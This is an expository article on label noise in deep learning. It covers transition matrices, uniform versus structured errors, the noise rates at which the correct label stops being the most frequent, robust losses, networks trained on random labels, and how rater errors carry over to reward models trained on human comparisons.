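# Random and Systematic Label Errors in Deep Learning, and What They Mean for Reward Models

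## Wrong labels and the ways they can arise

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data from which a machine-learning system learns. The term is used in supervised classification, where a system learns to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes from examples that somebody has already labelled. An image classifier, for instance, trains on pictures with labels such as "truck" or "ship". Training adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels, and the developers hope that the network will then also sort new pictures correctly. The training procedure does not distinguish right labels from wrong ones, so a picture of a truck labelled "ship" adjusts the weights towards the output "ship", just as a picture of a real ship does.

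Every training example has a clean label, which is the correct one, and a noisy label, which is the one the training set records and may be wrong. The noise rate is the fraction of training examples whose recorded label is wrong, and it is a poor guide to the damage by itself. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) showed, in theory and in small experiments on synthetic data, that a classifier can withstand wrong labels on a large majority of examples if the errors are spread evenly at random. When the errors were concentrated on particular inputs, the same kind of network lost considerable accuracy at noise rates of only 10% or 20%.

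### Where the errors come from

Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, trace wrong labels to several sources. The labeller may have too little information, perhaps because the image is poor. Experts also make mistakes. Some questions are partly a matter of judgement, and two cardiologists can draw slightly different boundaries on the same electrocardiogram. Other labels go wrong in data entry or transmission. Frénay and Kabán cite estimates that such errors affect around 5% of entries in real-world databases.

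In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how often ordinary paid workers mislabel pictures. They had three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, at a base rate of three cents for ten pictures. Individual workers' labels were wrong about 18% of the time. Taking the majority vote lowered the error rate to 9%. When the researchers chose a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one, the error rate was 40%.

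Even the "correct" label can be a little arbitrary. In CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes, Wei and colleagues found pictures of a man holding up a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", so the many workers who chose "man" were counted as wrong.

### The transition matrix

To describe errors precisely, researchers use a transition matrix: a table with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded label. Its entries are

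Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(recorded label is j | true label is i, input is x).

Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries Tᵢᵢ(x) give the chance that the recorded label is correct. The table may change with the input x. The standard noise types differ in how much they restrict the table.

Uniform noise, also known as symmetric noise, uses none of it. Every example has the same chance ε of a wrong label, and every wrong class is equally likely. With c classes the diagonal entries are 1 − ε and all the others are ε/(c − 1). For three classes and a noise rate of 30%:

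| True class | Recorded "automobile" | Recorded "truck" | Recorded "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Truck | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Ship | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Class-dependent noise, or asymmetric noise, lets the rows differ but still ignores everything about the input apart from its true class. In this invented example, workers confuse automobiles with trucks and never get a ship wrong:

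| True class | Recorded "automobile" | Recorded "truck" | Recorded "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the three classes are equally common, the noise rate is again 30%. The spread, which is the number of wrong labels that examples of a given class can receive, is two for every class under the uniform matrix but one for automobiles and trucks under the class-dependent matrix. A smaller spread concentrates the errors on fewer wrong labels, which lowers the tipping point, the noise rate at which a wrong label becomes as frequent as the correct one. Benchmarks often use a spread of one for every class, either by moving a fixed share of each class into the next class on the list or by swapping labels within fixed pairs of classes.

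Feature-dependent noise, also called instance-dependent noise, is the general case, where the chance of an error depends on the input itself. Oyen and colleagues give blurry images as an example. Suppose that workers label 2% of sharp truck photographs as automobiles, but 60% of blurred ones. In the column order above, the truck row is (0.02, 0.98, 0) for a sharp picture and (0.60, 0.40, 0) for a blurred one. If one truck picture in five is blurred, 13.6% of all trucks are mislabeled. A table for the whole class shows only this average, which looks harmless, and not that the most common label for blurred trucks is wrong.

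Structured noise is a convenient name for both class-dependent and feature-dependent noise, as opposed to uniform noise. The older statistical terms can mislead. Frénay and Kabán call uniform noise "completely at random", but their noise "at random" may depend on the true class, and they call feature-dependent noise "not at random".

Human label errors seem to be a mixture of random and systematic ones. Wei and colleagues found that workers labeling CIFAR-10 images confused most classes with one or a few similar ones, and made other mistakes at a low and roughly even rate. They confused trucks and automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time. They also favored some labels, choosing "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer" more often than the images warranted.

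The true class does not fully explain the errors, either. Wei and colleagues split the pictures of each true class into five clusters of similar images and found that the recorded labels were distributed differently across clusters. When they generated artificial errors from the same class-level matrix, the distributions were nearly alike. A statistical test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 10⁻³⁶. Human errors therefore depend on the input, and the agreement among workers gives a rough idea of how strongly. If every picture had had the same chance of an error, all three workers would have been right on about 56% of the pictures. They were right on about 60%, so the mistakes were concentrated on some pictures or classes, but not overwhelmingly.

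Anyone who knows the transition matrix can use it to correct training. Researchers are still working on how to estimate it from data, as the title of *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) suggests.

### The same percentage can mean different noise rates

Researchers define uniform noise in two ways, as *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) points out, so a reader comparing experiments should check which definition each one uses. Some researchers pick a share of the examples and replace each label with one of the wrong classes. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines symmetric noise this way, and the stated percentage is then the true noise rate. Others draw the replacement from all the classes, so some of the replaced labels are still correct and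 the true noise rate is lower than the stated percentage. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used this second method in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), a much-cited paper on networks that memorise random labels.

When noisy labels are drawn from all c classes, including the true one, the true noise rate is the stated percentage times (c − 1)/c. With ten classes, a stated 50% means 45% of labels are wrong, and a stated 80% means 72% are. The difference matters most at very high rates. *XMix* (2026), a method for heavily mislabelled data, covers stated rates of uniform noise up to 98%. With ten classes, if the draw includes the true class, 98% noise leaves the correct label on 11.8% of the examples and puts each wrong label on 9.8%, so the correct label is still the most frequent. If the draw excludes the true class, the correct label remains on only 2% of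 the examples, and each wrong label appears on nearly 11%.

With two classes the factor is one half, so a stated noise rate of 40% can mean that either 40% or 20% of the labels are wrong. A single paper can use both conventions. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) includes the true label in one table, to match earlier results, and excludes it in the other experiments. *DivideMix* (2020) has a separate table for noise that never keeps the true label.

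### Why the test set must be clean

Developers judge a classifier on a test set, which they hold back from training. If the same workers labelled both sets, the test labels contain the same sort of errors as the training labels. Clean accuracy is the fraction of the model's predictions that match the correct test labels, and noisy accuracy is the fraction that match the test labels with these errors.

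The two can point in opposite directions. The experiments in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, and put errors on 35% of the labels. For the feature-dependent version, the experimenters used a trained network to find pictures that resembled another class, and switched their labels to that class. They then measured accuracy on a set with the same kind of errors and on a clean one:

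| Errors in 35% of labels | Noisy accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58% | 89% |
| Class-dependent | 60% | 89% |
| Feature-dependent | 83% | 76% |

Under uniform noise, the network names the right class for 89% of the pictures but matches only 58% of the noisy labels, because only 65% of those labels are right (0.89 × 0.65 ≈ 0.58). The 83% match under feature-dependent noise is more worrying. A perfect classifier would match only 65% of those labels, so a network can reach 83% only by reproducing many of the errors. A developer with no clean labels would see only the 58% and the 83%, and would prefer the second network even though it is worse.

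### Errors as coin flips

The simplest model of random error is older than deep learning. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits its first formal treatment in learning theory to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. In their running example, a new customs official tries to learn a rule for recognising smugglers from travellers whose luggage has just been searched. The search occasionally gives the wrong verdict. In the model, each verdict has the same probability η, called the noise rate, of being reversed, regardless of who the traveller is or whether other verdicts are reversed. Angluin and Laird require η to be below one half, because at one half the verdicts carry no information.

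Learning still works under these conditions, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Take a candidate rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with the reported verdict when the rule is wrong and the report right, or the rule right and the report wrong. Together that happens at the rate

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the reports at the rate η. Every other rule disagrees more often, so with enough examples the official can keep the rule with the fewest disagreements. Noise increases the number of examples needed. At η = 0.4, a rule that is wrong about one traveller in ten disagrees with 42% of the reports, against 40% for the correct rule, so it takes many examples to tell them apart.

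Angluin and Laird also showed where the argument fails. Suppose 10% of the examples are of kind a and 90% are of kind b, and both kinds truly belong to the category. The reports are wrong on 60% of the a items and 48% of the b items, so the average noise rate is 49.2%, still under one half. The correct rule, "both belong", therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the reports, while the wrong rule, "only b belongs", disagrees with 47.2%. The wrong rule fits better, and more data of the same sort would only make the learner more confident in it. The customs official was protected because the coin flip did not depend on the traveller, and an average error rate below one half does not give the same protection.

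### From classes to comparisons

Two labels are also all that a human comparison offers. A reward model is a network that gives a score to each response of an AI system, and its training data are comparisons: a rater looks at two responses and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained such models on people's choices between one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and developers have since applied the method to the written answers of chat assistants. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that for responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

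P(rater prefers A) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The chance that the rater picks A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is higher by 2. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices, and the AI system then learns to produce responses that score highly.

A preference flip is a comparison recorded in the wrong direction, the two-label version of a wrong class label. Christiano and colleagues allowed for flips by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which makes 5% of the answers wrong because a random choice between two options is wrong half the time. As in Angluin and Laird's noise model, each label has the same chance of being flipped. This assumption fits a rater who occasionally hits the wrong key, but not one who picks the longer answer whenever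 the subject is unfamiliar. The second rater's errors are systematic because they recur on inputs with a recognisable property, and a network that can detect that property can predict them. For reward models, the question is which kinds of rater error average out in training and which the model learns as if they were correct.

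## Why the most frequent label wins

With unlimited data, a learner can determine exactly how often each label is recorded for any input. If it has no other information, its best guess is the most frequent label, and this guess is right whenever the correct label is still the most frequent one.

Unlike the ideal learner, a real network usually gets only one label for each picture, so it has to pool the labels of pictures it treats as similar. If it is large enough, it can instead memorise each picture's label. The ideal learner is still worth studying because it helps distinguish errors that can be overcome with more data from those that more data would only reinforce.

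### The noisy posterior

Write pᵢ(x) for the probability that the true class of input x is i. The list of these probabilities is the clean posterior. For a sharp photograph of a truck, nearly all the probability is on "truck", while a murky one might be 60% truck and 40% automobile. Write qⱼ(x) for the probability that the recorded label is j, which gives the noisy posterior. A recorded label j can come from any true class i, so we add up the routes:

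qⱼ(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) Tᵢⱼ(x).

Each clean probability is weighted by the matching entry of the transition matrix. The ideal learner learns the noisy posterior, q, although its developers wanted the clean posterior, p. Ordinary training also leads toward q. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the recorded label. Olmin and Lindsten (2021) point out in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that, over unlimited noisy data, the average penalty is lowest when the network's outputs equal q.

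The learner predicts the class with the largest q, and the best possible prediction is the class with the largest p. Where the true class is certain, p is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, so q is that class's row of the transition matrix. The prediction is then right if the diagonal entry is the largest in the row. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the classes do not overlap, meeting this condition at every input is both necessary and sufficient for the best possible predictions.

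### How much noise it takes

Under uniform noise at rate ε with c classes, a recorded label k is either a true k that survived, with probability (1 − ε)pₖ, or an error from one of the other classes, with probability (1 − pₖ)ε/(c − 1). Adding the two gives

qₖ = (1 − cε/(c − 1)) pₖ + ε/(c − 1).

Every class has the same multiplier and the same constant, so the classes keep their order as long as the multiplier is positive. The multiplier is positive when ε < (c − 1)/c, the tipping point that Oyen and colleagues derive for uniform noise. That threshold is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand.

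For class-dependent noise, suppose that a fraction ε of the labels on a class are wrong and that these errors fall equally on s wrong labels. The correct label then has probability 1 − ε, and each of the s wrong labels has probability ε/s. The correct label is the most frequent as long as 1 − ε > ε/s, or ε < s/(s + 1). This limit depends on s but not on the total number of classes. It is 50% when s = 1, 67% when s = 2, 83% when s = 5, and 90% when s = 9, the same as for uniform noise over ten classes.

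This is how the ten-class case looks at an input whose true class is certain:

| Noise rate | Correct label | Each of nine wrong labels (uniform noise) | The only wrong label (spread of one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 3.3% | 30% |
| 49% | 51% | 5.4% | 49% |
| 60% | 40% | 6.7% | 60% |
| 89% | 11% | 9.9% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

At 60% noise, the ideal learner is still always right when there are nine possible wrong labels, but always wrong when there is only one. Its accuracy drops all at once as noise increases, though Oyen and colleagues approximate the drop with a smooth curve. The small networks they trained did lose accuracy near the noise levels where the ideal learner fails.

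Human errors rarely split evenly among the wrong labels. If the most common wrong label accounts for a share a of the errors on a class, the tipping point is 1/(1 + a), by the same algebra. For example, if workers mislabel trucks as "automobile" in half of their errors and scatter the rest, the tipping point is 67%, however many other labels they use.

The formula s/(s + 1) also assumes that the true class is certain, and it can greatly overestimate the tolerable noise rate where classes overlap. Suppose a photograph is a truck with probability 50%, an automobile with 45% and a ship with 5%. One truck in five is labeled "automobile", one automobile in five "ship", and one ship in five "truck". The spread is one, so the formula gives a limit of 50%, and the noise rate is only 20%. But the recorded label is "truck" with probability 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41% and "automobile" with probability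 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 46%, so the top prediction changes from truck to automobile.

Uniform noise at a rate below (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes, cannot change which label is most frequent at an input, because it favours no class. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is essentially the only kind of noise that preserves the top prediction for every possible clean posterior. The errors at each input must fall equally on all the wrong classes, but within that limit their rate may differ from one input to the next. If the errors favoured some class even slightly, they would change the top prediction in some close calls.

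### A low average can hide a majority of wrong labels

The derivation treats each input separately, so the ideal learner can be wrong about particular inputs even when the noise rate for the whole training set is low. In the earlier example, workers labelled most blurred trucks as automobiles, so the ideal learner classifies every blurred truck as an automobile. Since one truck in five is blurred, it misclassifies 20% of trucks, although only 13.6% of truck labels are wrong. If the same number of errors had been spread evenly over all trucks, it would have made no mistakes.

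Label errors can reduce the ideal learner's accuracy by at most twice the noise rate, ρ. A rule's accuracy on the recorded labels can differ from its accuracy on the correct labels by at most ρ, because the two sets of labels disagree on only that share of examples. The rule that best fits the recorded labels can therefore score up to ρ higher on them than on the correct labels, while the truly best rule can score up to ρ lower, so their true accuracies differ by at most 2ρ. The loss approaches this limit when just over half of the labels in one region are wrong and all the labels elsewhere are correct. An average noise rate of 20% can then make the ideal learner wrong about nearly 40% of inputs.

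Oyen and colleagues study which inputs are most damaging to mislabel. Suppose the true class k at some input has clean probability pₖ, the runner-up j has pⱼ, and a share r of the k labels there turn into j. The top prediction flips when (1 − r)pₖ < pⱼ + r pₖ, or r > (pₖ − pⱼ)/(2pₖ). If the true class is certain, r must exceed one half. If the split is 60 to 40, one sixth is enough, but the learner loses less because its accuracy falls only from 60% to 40%. They conclude that errors do the most damage far from the boundary between two classes, where they can create a false boundary. This is true per input, but an ideal learner loses the same amount per wrong label in both places, about two points of accuracy for each point of noise, if there are just enough errors to flip the prediction.

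Errors that depend on the input can also be harmless. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study two classes where the chance of a flip, f(x), varies freely with the input but is the same for both true labels. With p and q now standing for the clean and noisy probabilities of the first class,

q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) (p(x) − ½).

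If f(x) is below one half everywhere, the factor is positive and q is on the same side of one half as p. A method that approaches the best possible classifier on the noisy data therefore also approaches the best one on clean data. The excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2f_max) times the excess error on noisy labels, where f_max is the highest flip rate at any input. If f_max is 45%, the excess error on clean labels can be up to ten times as large.

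This result doesn't cover the blurred trucks, because it assumes that flip rates are below 50% everywhere. The flip rates must also be equal in both directions. If 30% of trucks become automobiles and no automobiles become trucks, a photograph that is 60% likely to be a truck receives the label "truck" only 42% of the time, so "automobile" becomes the more frequent label. Menon and colleagues also assume a model flexible enough to represent the best classifier. A model that can only draw straight boundaries may place them differently when some regions are noisier than others, even if no region has a majority of wrong labels.

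### The probabilities go wrong first

Noise distorts the predicted probabilities well before it changes the top prediction. In the ten-class table, a learner trained on labels with 60% uniform noise correctly predicts "truck" for a picture that is certainly a truck, but gives that label a probability of only 40% instead of 100%.

Olmin and Lindsten prove this for label errors that are equally likely to produce any wrong class, even if the error rate varies with the input. The noisy posterior has the same decision boundaries as the clean one, but it is more spread out on average and is not calibrated. If a model is calibrated, 40% of the predictions it makes with 40% confidence are correct. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to separate two rings of points and flipped 20% of the training labels. The network reached 98.4% accuracy on clean test data, compared with 99.2% for one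 trained without noise, but its predicted probabilities were visibly less certain.

Someone who only wants the most likely class can ignore this, but it matters to anyone who acts on a different threshold. Menon and colleagues show that, for a threshold t on the clean probability p(x), p(x) > t is equivalent to q(x) > t + f(x)(1 − 2t), where q(x) is the noisy probability and f(x) is the flip rate. The correction disappears only at t = ½. Suppose a clinic recalls patients with more than a 10% chance of a disease, and 20% of the diagnoses in its training data are flipped at random. The right cut-off on the noisy probabilities is 26%. If the clinic kept the 10% cut-off, it would recall everybody, since q(x) never falls below 20%. If the flip rate differs between patients in an unknown way, no single cut-off is right.

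Flips can also change the ranking of inputs. An input with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 40% has q = 0.58, while one with p = 0.7 and no flips has q = 0.70, so the input with the lower p ranks higher. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives if, roughly speaking, flips are most common on the closest calls and become rarer as the answer becomes clearer. This condition is plausible when labellers make mistakes on hard cases, but much less so when they respond to some irrelevant feature. Both kinds of error affect reward models, whose scores come from such probabilities.

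### Losses on which even errors cancel

Some researchers have tried to make training insensitive to noise by changing the penalty, or loss function. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if, for any output of the network, the penalties for all c possible labels add up to the same constant C. If L is the penalty for the correct label, the penalties for the wrong ones must then add up to C − L. Under uniform noise the expected penalty for an example is

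(1 − ε)L + (ε/(c − 1))(C − L) = εC/(c − 1) + (1 − cε/(c − 1))L.

The multiplier is the same as in the noisy posterior. Below the tipping point it is positive, so the network with the lowest average loss on noisy labels also has the lowest average loss on clean ones. This holds for any data and any family of models, even a small one, so it is more general than Menon and colleagues' result.

Mean absolute error is a symmetric loss. If the network gives probability u to the recorded label, the penalty is 2 − 2u, and the penalties for all c labels always sum to 2c − 2. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, and its penalty has no upper limit. If the recorded label is wrong and the network gives it a probability of 0.0001, the penalty is about 9.2 under cross-entropy, while under mean absolute error it can never exceed 2.

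The guarantee is weaker for other kinds of noise. Ghosh and colleagues extend it to errors that are spread evenly over the wrong classes but whose rate varies between inputs, and to class-dependent errors that leave the correct label the most frequent in each class. Both extensions require that some model in the family achieves exactly zero loss on clean data, a condition they admit is restrictive. If the rate varies between inputs and the best achievable clean loss is above zero, a model trained on noisy labels can have a clean loss up to 1/(1 − cη/(c − 1)) times the best achievable, where c is the number of classes and η is the highest noise rate at any input. With ten classes and a highest rate of 60%, this is a factor of three.

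Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues show a benefit, though a smaller one than the theorem might suggest. With 60% uniform noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks trained with mean absolute error reached 98% clean accuracy, against 59% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 53% and 31%, compared with 78% for both losses without noise. The theorem concerns the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, and doesn't guarantee that training on a finite set will reach it. Ghosh and colleagues also note that mean absolute error trains slowly, because the signal that adjusts the weights can fade early.

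Olmin and Lindsten doubt that the theorem explains even the good results. They trained small networks on MNIST with 30% and 50% uniform noise. With mean absolute error and random starting weights, clean accuracy stayed high, as it had for Ghosh and colleagues. They then trained with the same loss, but started from the weights of networks that had memorised the noisy labels under cross-entropy. These networks overfitted and reached a lower training loss than the networks that started from random weights. The apparently robust networks must therefore have been stuck in a local minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help although better settings exist elsewhere. The theorem does not guarantee that training will stop at such a point.

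Training with a symmetric loss also discards the class probabilities. With two classes, the output that minimises mean absolute error is 1 for the more likely class and 0 for the other, even when the two are almost equally likely. Cross-entropy also preserves an ideal learner's top prediction, so Olmin and Lindsten see no theoretical reason to prefer a symmetric loss. Their argument seems right for unlimited data, but it doesn't establish which loss does better in an ordinary training run. Researchers are still developing symmetric losses, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for turning a non-symmetric loss into a symmetric one.

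### Whether networks approach the ideal

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) connect the ideal learner to actual networks in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. They rely on L₁-consistency, which means that the average absolute gap between the network's probabilities and the noisy posterior q shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Earlier theorists had proved this for certain networks, including some with more weights than training examples. Under uniform noise below (c − 1)/c, q ranks the classes in the same order as p, so the network's accuracy approaches the best possible without anyone knowing the noise rate or correcting for it. An earlier guarantee, for networks whose training stops early, covered noise rates only up to 1/(4(c − 1)), which is 2.8% for ten classes.

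The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on consistency. Consistency describes the limit as the number of examples grows, and does not specify how many are needed. For networks with more weights than examples, it requires particular choices of starting weights, step size and number of training steps. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce these conditions in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, yet accuracy declined only slowly until close to the tipping point. They take this as a hint that a weaker condition might be enough.

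The theorem also covers only uniform noise. For two classes with unequal flip rates α and β, both below one half, Priebe and colleagues cite a result by Lugosi from 1992. A consistent learner that does not know the rates may end up with an error of up to

1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2 max(α, β))

times the lowest achievable one. Flip rates of 30% and 10% give a factor of two. Where the classes do not overlap, the lowest achievable error is zero, and twice zero is still zero.

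### What the noise costs in data

Even where the correct label is the most frequent, a narrow lead takes many examples to detect. Zhu and colleagues measure the lead with what they call relative signal strength. At an input x, let q_max and p_max be the largest noisy and clean probabilities. The strength is

M(x) = minⱼ (q_max(x) − qⱼ(x)) / (p_max(x) − pⱼ(x)),

where j runs over the classes and a ratio of zero to zero counts as infinite. Each ratio compares the noisy lead over class j with the clean lead, and the smallest one counts. If the clean posterior is (0, 1, 0) and the noisy one is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. It is zero wherever the two posteriors have different top classes. Under uniform noise it equals the familiar multiplier 1 − cε/(c − 1) at every input.

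Suppose that the strength exceeds some level κ on all but a share δ of inputs. Zhu and colleagues then consider the simplest possible method, which treats the noisy labels as correct and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. Its expected excess error on clean labels is at most about

δ + (1/κ)√(V/n),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and V measures the complexity of the family of rules. They also prove that no method with access only to noisy labels can guarantee much better across all problems of this kind. The second term shrinks as data accumulate, though halving the signal strength means collecting about four times as many examples. With ten classes, 60% uniform noise leaves a strength of one third and multiplies the data requirement by roughly nine. At 80% noise the strength is one ninth and the factor is 81. The first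 term does not shrink at all. Reducing it takes information from outside the noisy labels, such as trusted data or knowledge of the transition matrix.

An experiment by Menon and colleagues illustrates the second term. They took the digits 6 and 7 from MNIST, removed borderline examples so that a straight boundary could separate the rest, and flipped labels with a probability that was highest near the boundary but always below one half. An ideal learner would reach 100% clean accuracy. Ridge regression, a least-squares method with a penalty on large weights, reached 94% when 30% of labels were wrong and 69% when 45% were.

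The bound showing that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal is useful only if the family of rules is simple relative to the number of examples. Deep networks tend to violate this condition, since a large network trained from scratch can fit nearly any labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such networks overfit and that specialised methods often beat them. They suggest taking features from a network trained without labels and fitting only a simple linear classifier to the noisy labels. With features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, they reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 using the majority-vote labels that Wei and colleagues had collected, and 95.7% using the set in which 40% of the labels are wrong. Much of this accuracy is due to the features, which the wrong labels could not affect.

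Zhu and colleagues also used these features to estimate how often the most frequent human label for a picture is wrong. They trained one linear classifier on the correct labels and another on the set with 40% wrong labels, then treated the two classifiers' outputs as the clean and noisy posteriors. The top classes differed on at most about 4% of pictures. They call this estimate a conjecture, and it depends on how well two linear classifiers approximate the real posteriors. If the estimate is roughly right, more data would average out most of these human errors, but a learner would still misclassify the remaining few per cent of pictures however many more labels the same workers supplied.

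## Networks trained on uniformly random wrong labels

To test how easily networks can memorise their training labels, Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one. The images then gave no clue to their labels, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. All five network designs fitted at least 99.3% of the random labels but scored about 10% on the test set, the same as guessing. With the original labels, the same designs also fitted nearly the whole training set, and the best scored 86% on the test set without any special measures against overfitting.

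Zhang and colleagues did not need to change the training settings for the random labels, and training took only slightly longer. They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, and the network fitted 95% of the random labels. They also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, and the smallest network they tested had 1.2 million.

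It is puzzling that such networks ever generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that they are not limited to representing simple rules, since that limit would have stopped them from fitting the random labels. Regularisation, meaning measures that discourage overfitting, does not explain why they generalise either. On ImageNet, a network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with two common measures in use, though one smaller network on CIFAR-10 failed to fit them when Zhang and colleagues penalised large weights. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted every label, and test error at the end of training rose steadily with the share of random labels.

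In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found that networks can learn well even when most labels are wrong.

### A hundred random labels for each clean one

Rolnick and colleagues started with a set of correctly labelled pictures and added α randomly labelled pictures for each one. They drew the random labels from all the classes, so some were correct by chance. With ten classes and α = 20, two of the twenty random labels are correct on average. Adding the clean label makes three correct labels in 21, or 14.3%, while each wrong class gets two in 21, or 9.5%. In general, with c classes, the correct label has a share of (1 + α/c)/(1 + α) and each wrong one has (α/c)/(1 + α), a difference of 1/(1 + α).

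These are the results at the highest noise level for each collection, on clean test sets:

| Collection | α | Share of correct label | Share of each wrong label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top five) |

For the ImageNet figure, a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. Although 83% of the ImageNet labels are wrong, the correct label is still about 200 times as frequent as any particular wrong one. The MNIST result is more impressive, because the correct label is only one percentage point more common than each wrong one, and the noise rate of 89.1% is just below the 90% at which all ten labels would be equally common.

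Larger networks lost less accuracy. At α = 100 on MNIST, the accuracy of a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to 40%, while a four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images, reached the 91% in the table. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network lost less accuracy than convolutional networks with four or six layers. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) also found that noisy versions of MNIST needed larger networks than the original. It suggests that spare capacity lets a network fit the bad examples without disturbing what it has learned from the good ones. It found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10, so the benefit of size may not be general.

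The effect of random labels also depended on which pictures carried them. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100 to the CIFAR-10 training set, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Adding randomly labelled images of pure static did not noticeably reduce accuracy. A wrong label on static presumably affects features that the network hardly uses for real photographs, whereas labelling a truck "ship" directly interferes with learning to recognise trucks.

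### Why the design favours robustness

Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of clean examples fixed as they added noisy ones. In most experiments, including those of Zhang and colleagues, the training set stays the same size and each new error replaces a correct label. If all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 are the clean examples, α = 10 gives 550,000 examples, about 100,000 of them correctly labeled. An ordinary 50,000-picture training set with the same noise rate, 82%, would have only about 9,000 correct labels.

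Results on ordinary training sets are much worse. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports 54% clean accuracy for a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a stated uniform noise rate of 80%. Rolnick and colleagues report 85% at a noise rate of 82%. The networks and training procedures differed, so the number of correct labels may not explain the whole gap. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones.

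Their pictures also repeat. For most experiments they drew the noisy examples from the clean set, so at α = 100 each digit appears 101 times, once with a guaranteed correct label and 100 times with a random one. A network that gives the same output every time it processes the same picture cannot match all these contradictory labels, so it cannot memorise them as the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did. The best it can do on a single picture is to reproduce how often each label occurs. That would not be enough, because by a rough calculation the correct label is the most frequent for only about one picture in six. Chance differences between the label counts easily exceed the correct label's average lead of one. To reach 91% accuracy, the network has to pool labels across many similar digits.

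Rolnick and colleagues checked whether repetition mattered by training on 2,500 clean digits plus noisy examples, which either repeated those digits or came from the rest of MNIST. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that repetition made little difference. But MNIST has only 60,000 training digits, enough for at most 23 fresh noisy examples per clean one, so the check cannot cover 100 noisy examples per clean one (α = 100).

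Tuning the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, also helped the networks. Rolnick and colleagues trained with four learning rates at every noise level and kept the best result. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the best rate for clean data was unstable once they added noise, so a developer who kept that rate would have seen a much less robust network. The researchers still needed a reliable way to compare settings, and they warn that evaluation still requires test labels checked by experts.

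The errors in these experiments never depended on anything in the picture beyond its true class. Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured certain wrong classes, and the networks still performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one.

### The cost in data

Rolnick and colleagues varied the number of clean digits at each noise level. Accuracy was poor below a critical number and levelled off soon above it. The networks needed about 2,000 clean digits to reach 90% accuracy at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50.

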